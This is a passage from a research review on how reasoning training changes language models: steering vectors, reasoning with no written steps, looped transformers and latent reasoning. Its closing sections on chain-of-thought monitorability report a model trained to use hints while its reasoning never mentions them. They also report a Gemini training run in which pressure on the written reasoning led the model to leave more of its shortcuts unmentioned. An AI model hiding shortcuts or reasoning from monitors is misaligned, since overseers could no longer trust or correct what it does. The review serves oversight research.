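These controls show that not just any disturbance would help, and that choosing the wrong category loses most of the gain.

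Comparing the learned vectors with random ones reveals less about what the learned vectors do. Random vectors are easy to outperform because pushing activations in a meaningless direction usually damages the text. The learned vectors were trained to reproduce the reasoning model's tokens, so a "verification" vector might only raise the probability of words that the reasoning model tends to write when verifying. A stricter control would train vectors in the same way after shuffling the category labels. If those vectors worked nearly as well, the categories would not correspond to separate reasoning behaviors.

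The controls also don't measure how much the reasoning model contributes by choosing the steering categories and positions. Venhoff and colleagues argue that a few vectors, applied to about 5% to 12% of tokens in the Open-Reasoner-Zero pairs, can't carry enough information to produce correct answers. A rough calculation weakens this argument. If a hybrid steers 50 of 1,000 tokens and has 15 categories, the choice of categories can carry up to 50 × log₂ 15, or about 195 bits, and the choice of positions up to about 286 more. For comparison, Olmo's opening cue carried at most 4.3 bits.

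The actual amount is probably much lower. The autoencoder learned its categories without seeing any answers, and many of the positions can be predicted from the base model's own uncertainty. The reasoning model is unlikely to convey full solutions through this channel, but it can supply a judgment that depends on the problem, such as when to doubt the last result. Recognizing that moment may require understanding the mistake, in which case knowing "when" includes a large part of the reasoning.

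The hybrid gives the base model less help than Zhang and colleagues did when they inserted the trained model's own tokens, because the base model still has to produce the token itself after general steering. To show that base models need only better timing, researchers would have to replace the reasoning model's classifier with one that reads the base model's activations. The hybrid could then solve new problems without the reasoning model.

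### Vectors that are the same for every problem

Another way to do without the reasoning model is to train constant vectors by reinforcement learning. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, added one trainable vector to the output of each layer and froze all the original weights. Only a correct answer in a box earned a reward. For Llama-3.1-8B, this means training 131,072 numbers, equal to about 0.002% of the model's weight count. Every token of every problem gets the same vectors, so they can't carry information about a particular problem.

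The table shows results for the two general-purpose base models, trained and tested on the same type of problem. The last column gives the untrained model's score in Venhoff and colleagues' study, which used a different prompt and had a language model grade the answers.

| Model | Benchmark | Untrained | Only vectors trained | All weights trained | Untrained, Venhoff and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
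| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 0.6% | 73.8% | 78.9% | 51.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 1.1% | 70.4% | 76.5% | 45.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH | 1.5% | 51.4% | 44.5% | 39.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | 0.8% | 22.1% | 27.4% | 32.3% |

The vectors recover 92% to 94% of the gain on GSM8K when measured against the paper's own baseline. But an untrained score near zero mostly reflects how the model presented its answers. With the baselines in the last column, the vectors would recover about 80% of the gain on GSM8K, which is still a large share. The MATH result for Llama is much less impressive, because full training left the model scoring lower than the untrained model did under the other conditions.

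Sinii and colleagues infer that the reasoning skills already existed in the base model. This inference depends on their stated assumption that a steering vector can only amplify features the network already has. But a constant added at an early layer affects every later layer and could produce combinations of activations that ordinary text never does. A safer conclusion is that the frozen weights can compute these solutions when something shifts the activations into the right state. Repeated sampling is a better test of whether the base model ever enters that state by itself.

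Part of the shift is very simple. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained a vector at one layer at a time. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at the last layer alone closed more than half of the gap to full training. No later layer processes this vector, so it can only make some tokens more likely and others less likely. It mainly raised the probability that an answer begins with "To". Starting the answer with "To", without the vector, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the equivalent word was "Step", and the last-layer vector helped much less.

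Vectors at earlier layers affected more than the opening. The vector at the second-to-last layer also made words about procedure more likely, such as "calculations" instead of "solution", and did the same for new lines and comments in Python code. Its effect came mainly through the feed-forward network, and it hardly changed which tokens the Qwen model attended to.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah et al., 2026) reduced the number of trained values much further. Its method changes the weights instead of adding to the activations, but it restricts the change to fixed random patterns and trains only the size of each pattern. With 13 trained numbers (26 bytes), reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, while supervised fine-tuning reached 83%. Thirteen numbers can't store much new mathematics, so the model must already have contained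 nearly all the knowledge it needed.

This conclusion applies best to easy problems and well-prepared models. In a second setup, with harder training problems, the same instruction-tuned model started at 88.2% on GSM8K, and training 13 parameters raised it to 91.8%. Across six benchmarks, this recovered about two thirds of the gain from full training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has had no instruction tuning, needed 392 trained parameters to recover 70% of its gain. Even with 100,352, it scored 30.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 40.0% after full training. Morris and colleagues note that the pretraining data for Qwen models may have included similar problems.

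### Whether failed steering means new skills

Venhoff and colleagues interpret the low recovery for distilled models as a sign that distillation adds new behaviors, but they acknowledge that their vectors may be too limited to reproduce the change. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, give good reason to take this possibility seriously.

Researchers started with Qwen3 models and DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models, and trained one constant vector per layer to imitate a teacher model that had been through reinforcement learning. The starting models already reason at length, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary base models. On most tasks, the vectors recovered more than 85% of the teacher's gain over the starting model. They did much worse when the teacher had not been trained by reinforcement learning, and some runs collapsed.

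Cai and colleagues attribute the difference to how far apart the teacher and student models are. When they were close, constant vectors worked about as well as training all the weights. When they were further apart, full training worked best, followed by small adjustments to the weights, then constant vectors. A constant vector adds the same shift everywhere, so it fails when the right correction depends on the context, even if the student has the necessary skills.

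Within a single model, constant vectors worked poorly in layers near the output, but Cai and colleagues improved them by letting their strength vary from token to token. More than one set of vectors could improve reasoning. On a science benchmark, a 1.5B model scored 67.5% with the first set and 62.0% with the eighth, which was at right angles to all seven earlier sets. A vector that improves reasoning is therefore not necessarily the direction that the trained model uses. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, however, two alternative vectors at right angles to the originals did not match them.

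A larger gap between R1's style and the base model's could explain much of the contrast Venhoff and colleagues found between the distilled and Open-Reasoner-Zero pairs. Their hybrids steered 12% to 24% of tokens in the distilled pairs, about twice the share in the Open-Reasoner-Zero pairs, so the distilled models disagreed with their bases more often. The vectors also fitted the distilled models' tokens less well during training. Venhoff and colleagues count this poorer fit as independent support for their conclusion, but a larger gap in style would be enough to produce both results.

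A distilled model that stays close to its base would help separate the two explanations. Kim and colleagues trained one by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on solutions from its own RLVR-trained version. If a hybrid recovered most of that model's gain, the low numbers for DeepSeek's models would be due to what R1 taught them, or how differently it writes, rather than to imitation as a training method.

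## How much of the reasoning happens outside the written steps

Steering shows what a base model's weights can do when researchers push its activations into the right state. To find out how much reasoning a model does internally without such help, researchers can make it answer without writing any steps first. If it still solves multi-step problems, it must have carried out the steps in its activations. OpenAI's results suggest that this ability comes largely from pretraining, although they don't rule out a contribution from reasoning training. Some newer architectures can also do more computation before each token, so the length of a written trace is a poor guide to how much reasoning took place.

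### What an immediate answer shows

Suppose a model has to add the number of US states to the atomic number of carbon. If it can write out its reasoning, it can write 50 and 6 before adding them. In a test without chain of thought, it has to begin its reply with 56. If 56 is a single token, the model must find both numbers and add them in one forward pass, so its activations must contain the numbers or something equivalent. A correct answer shows that the model used the numbers, rather than only that they are readable, which is all a probe could show.

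A wrong answer is less informative because the model may have found both numbers and failed to add them, or it may have found them so late that too few layers remained for the addition.

The test is also easy to get wrong. A model that has seen the question before can recall the answer without any steps, so it is safer to build questions from randomly combined facts. Long answers give the model extra forward passes, and later tokens can build on earlier ones. Ma and colleagues found that a model whose thinking block is skipped may reason in its reply instead. It is cleaner to write the start of the reply for the model, up to "The answer is", and grade only the next few tokens. Outside researchers can't always do this with commercial models, because users can't turn off thinking in some of them.

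To compare models of very different ability, researchers can convert no-CoT scores into a time horizon. This is the length of problem, measured by how long people need to solve it, at which the model succeeds half the time. The researchers time people on each problem, record whether the model solves it, and fit a curve such as

p(t) = σ(a − b · log₂ t)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the number of minutes people need, a and b are the fitted numbers, and σ is the same function that linear probes use. The horizon is the value of t at which p is one half, which is 2^(a/b) minutes. If a model solves 80% of one-minute problems and 20% of four-minute problems, a and b are both 1.39 and the horizon is two minutes.

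The time a person needs to solve a problem doesn't measure how many steps the model takes internally. A person may need a minute to multiply two three-digit numbers and a minute to plan a route through six towns, but one of these may be much harder for a transformer than the other. Time horizons based on human solving time are therefore comparable only if they come from similar problems.

### Whether pretraining or reasoning training builds the ability

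OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models reasoned better without written steps when the base model had lower perplexity, meaning that it predicted text better. Some changes to the architecture also helped. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a LessWrong post, compiles evidence that a base model's perplexity correlates strongly with its ability to reason without written steps after fine-tuning. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, likewise writes that with better pretraining the models "become much smarter even without using verbalized reasoning at all", though he gives no figures.

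A plausible reason for the link is that text often states results without the working. When a web page contains "17 × 24 = 408", the network can give 408 a high probability only by recalling it or computing it without written steps. Pretraining on trillions of tokens therefore includes many small no-CoT exercises.

However, such tokens have little effect on perplexity. If one token in a thousand depends on an unwritten calculation, and better pretraining raises that token's probability from 1% to 90%, perplexity falls by only about 0.45%, such as from 8.00 to 7.96. Perplexity probably predicts no-CoT ability mainly because larger models and better data improve both. draganover makes the stronger claim that improvements in perplexity consistently lead to better no-CoT ability, but a correlation doesn't establish that one causes the other.

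According to OpenAI, reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can both increase controllability, which is how far a model can shape its own written reasoning. OpenAI doesn't list either among the causes of better no-CoT reasoning in its summary of the results. This fits the cue and steering experiments, in which reinforcement learning mostly changed how a model used abilities it already had.

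The correlation between base models' perplexity and finished models' no-CoT horizons is still weak evidence that reasoning training adds nothing internally. It can show that better base models lead to better finished models, but not how much the later training added to each one. If three base models had no-CoT horizons of one, two and four minutes, and reasoning training doubled each of them, the base models' perplexity would predict the final horizons just as well as if training had changed nothing.

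A direct test would give a base model and successive checkpoints from its reinforcement learning the same problems to answer without chain of thought. The base model's prompt would need to include solved examples that go straight from question to answer. Without them, an apparent gain in internal reasoning might only reflect the trained model having learned the right answer format, which was a problem in several of the steering experiments.

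### Running the same layers several times

Changing the architecture can directly increase how much computation a model does without writing it down. A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth transformer, feeds the output of a block of layers back into the same block several times before producing a token. If F is the block and h the activations, running the block twice computes F(F(h)).

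Running a model's layers repeatedly adds depth without adding weights. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, a 2025 Google paper, reported that on many reasoning tasks a model with k layers run L times came close to an ordinary model with k × L layers, according to *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. By that rule, 12 layers run four times would perform much like 48 layers run once. The hardware still computes every repetition, so looping uses less memory than the deeper model but doesn't reduce the arithmetic.

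新智元 also describes a 3.5-billion-parameter model that performed like a 50-billion-parameter model when it repeated its middle block enough times. But the repetitions also raised its computation to roughly the level of a 50-billion-parameter model.

On 1 September 2026, shortly before the release of GPT-6 Astra, the technology publication The Information reported, citing an anonymous source, that the model uses recurrent depth. Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that such a model can do more of its reasoning before it writes anything, so it has less need to write out intermediate steps.

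Pachocki replied that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". Hashim points out that Pachocki didn't deny using recurrence. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. These replies make it very likely that Astra loops some of its layers.

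OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's architecture when it released the model, so outsiders can't convert the ratio into a number of layers. Pachocki's comparison resembles the measure in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*.

Doubling a model's depth adds little compared with letting it write out steps. In the problem of shuffling five objects, a model that applied one shuffle per layer could handle twice as many shuffles with twice as many layers. A model of the original depth could handle the same number by writing down the order of the objects halfway through and continuing from there. On this kind of task, one pass at double depth therefore does about as much as two ordinary passes, while a long chain of thought contains thousands of passes.

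But depth only sets an upper limit on how much reasoning a model can do outside the written steps. Two models with the same number of layers can differ greatly in how well they use them, and OpenAI's perplexity result suggests that better pretraining helps models use their layers better. Kahn reports that Pachocki expected written reasoning to become less revealing "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes".

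### Why a shorter trace is hard to interpret

Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that safety researchers see Astra doing less of its reasoning in visible text. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, thinks looping is probably not the cause. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it needs a shorter trace whatever its architecture. 机器之心's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, a Chinese translation of the article, highlights his comparison of two older OpenAI models. GPT-5.6 Luna used 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol to reach similar performance, and nobody concluded from this that Sol was hiding its reasoning.

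Raschka's explanation is reasonable, but token counts can't show whether it is right. A model may write less because it takes fewer unnecessary steps, or because it now does some of the necessary ones internally. Testing the model without chain of thought could help distinguish these. Taking fewer unnecessary steps would leave its immediate answers about as accurate as before, while more internal computation should improve them. An improvement still wouldn't prove that looping was responsible, since better pretraining can have the same effect in an ordinary transformer.

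Visible text has therefore become a less reliable sign of a reasoning model. If an ordinary model with 40 layers writes 1,000 tokens, its longest chain of computation can run through 40,000 layers. A model that runs the same 40 layers twice per token can reach that depth in 500 tokens, so it appears from its trace to have reasoned half as much.

Reasoning models are usually defined by their habit of writing out steps, not by how much computation they do. A looped base model could work through several steps and write only the answer. Boppana and colleagues found that, on recall questions, a reasoning model can write hundreds of tokens after its activations already indicate its choice. To learn what reasoning training adds, researchers need to compare models with the same architecture. Otherwise, a difference in unwritten reasoning may come from the loops rather than the training.

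### Reasoning without written steps

Looping repeats layers before each token, but the model still writes its steps. Latent reasoning removes the written steps. In one common design, the network uses its final activations as the next input without choosing a token. It repeats this for a set number of steps and then writes the answer. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits. The activations consist of hundreds or thousands of numbers, so they can represent several possibilities at once.

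Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning*, examined these steps using ProsQA, a set of problems that each come with a graph of the possible inferences. After every latent step, they decoded the activations into candidate words and recorded each candidate's probability.

In a six-step example, candidates close to the starting point of the graph gained probability first, then more distant ones, and finally possible answers. Later steps mostly moved probability among candidates the model had already found. A network can therefore work through a chain of inferences in order without writing any of them down.

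The researchers then tested what the model loses when a step is turned into a word. During the early steps, they converted the current state into its single most likely token, added that token to the model's context and let the latent reasoning continue. This markedly delayed the model's progress towards the right answer. Disturbing the activations by a similar amount had much less effect, so disruption alone doesn't explain the delay. The model appears to have been using information that a single token could not hold.

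After the right answer had formed, additional latent steps corrected some mistakes but also overturned some correct answers, with little net gain. Chen and colleagues trained a small program to estimate when further steps would stop helping. Using it improved accuracy in every setting they tested and reduced the number of latent steps by up to 29%. The largest gain was for a GPT-2 model on the arithmetic benchmark MultiArith, from 71.7% to 78.9%. A Llama model with about a billion parameters rose from 97.2% to 98.3%.

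They also calculated the accuracy the models would reach if each stopped at the first step that gave a correct answer. This requires the answer key and counts a model as correct if it is right at any point, much as pass@k does. The results with the trained program are a better guide to what stopping early can achieve.

All of these models are small and had special training in latent reasoning. The experiments therefore show that activations can carry a chain of inferences, but they do not show how much of this reasoning an ordinary reasoning model does between written tokens.

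### Whether the answer depends on the written steps

When a model writes out its reasoning, its answer may or may not depend on the text. Researchers can test this by editing the steps and letting the model finish. They could, for example, change the number of balls in the cans from 6 to 7 in the tennis-ball problem from Wei and colleagues' prompt. A model that relies on the written number should add 5 and 7 and answer 12. Researchers can also delete a step, replace it with filler or interrupt the reasoning early.

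How much the written steps matter depends on the task and the step. They were necessary for the gain on Wei and colleagues' word problems but mostly unnecessary on Boppana and colleagues' recall questions. Nikankin and colleagues found both necessary and removable steps within the same trace.

The results of planting a mistake in the written steps are particularly hard to interpret when comparing base and reasoning models. If the final answer doesn't change, the model may have ignored the edited step, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it. Reasoning models often check their work, so they could seem to depend less on their written steps than base models do, even if they read them more carefully. Deleting a step avoids planting a mistake, but the model may work out the missing result again.

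Training can also make the text more closely related to the answer. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this with mutual information, which for a given question is

I = H(answer) − H(answer | reasoning)

where H is entropy. If four answers are equally likely before anyone sees the reasoning, H is 2 bits. Reasoning that leaves only one possible answer provides 2 bits of information, and reasoning that fits all four equally well provides none. The reward needs no labels from people. It made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer even in models whose written reasoning had not deteriorated beforehand.

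High mutual information doesn't prove that the model used its reasoning to reach the answer. A model that chose an answer first and then wrote an argument for it could have equally high mutual information. Showing that the answer depends on the text requires editing the text and checking whether the answer changes.

### Whether the text mentions what influenced the answer

Written reasoning can also leave out something that changed the answer. To measure this, researchers can add a hint to a question, such as a remark that a professor favors option C. They then count how often the reasoning mentions the hint in cases where the model switches to the hinted answer. Because sampling is random, they also need to repeat the question without the hint to see how many answers would have changed anyway.

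In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar used GRPO to train Gemma 3 1B, a small instruction-tuned model, to use hints in multiple-choice questions while writing a plausible argument that didn't mention them. The model scored 98% with hints and 38% without, so the hints determined the outcome on at least 60% of the questions. Its reasoning never mentioned them. This extreme case shows that a model's written steps can be almost unrelated to how it reached its answer, but not that ordinary RLVR has this effect, because the researchers deliberately trained for it.

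Work by Anthropic and others has found unfaithful reasoning in language models. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, accepts that readers can't take everything in a chain of thought at face value. It tested whether the text still contains enough information to be useful in practice, and the results suggest that it might.

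Both findings can be true because some influences take more reasoning to act on than others. A hint that names the right option needs no working out, so a model can follow it in a single forward pass. A clue that takes a page of algebra to decipher can affect the answer only if the model does the algebra, and a model that can do little reasoning without a chain of thought has to write the algebra down. As models get better at reasoning without a chain of thought, more complicated influences can affect their answers without appearing in the text.

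OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that models' chains of thought became more informative about their behavior as the models reasoned for longer, and that they were far more informative than the models' actions and final outputs alone. This suggests that a reasoning model's long trace usually reveals more than a few prompted steps, although comparing reasoning lengths is not the same as comparing a base model with its trained version.

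The effect of reinforcement learning depends on whether the reward applies to the reasoning text. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an analysis from Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. The analysis covers a small training run in which the reward put direct pressure on the written reasoning. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%.

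In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the reward process, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end of training as at the beginning. Google takes this as evidence that pressure on the written reasoning, not reinforcement learning in general, made the model mention them less in the other run. If the model took more shortcuts as training went on, a constant number of mentions would mean that it left a growing share unmentioned, so reporting that share for both runs would strengthen the comparison.
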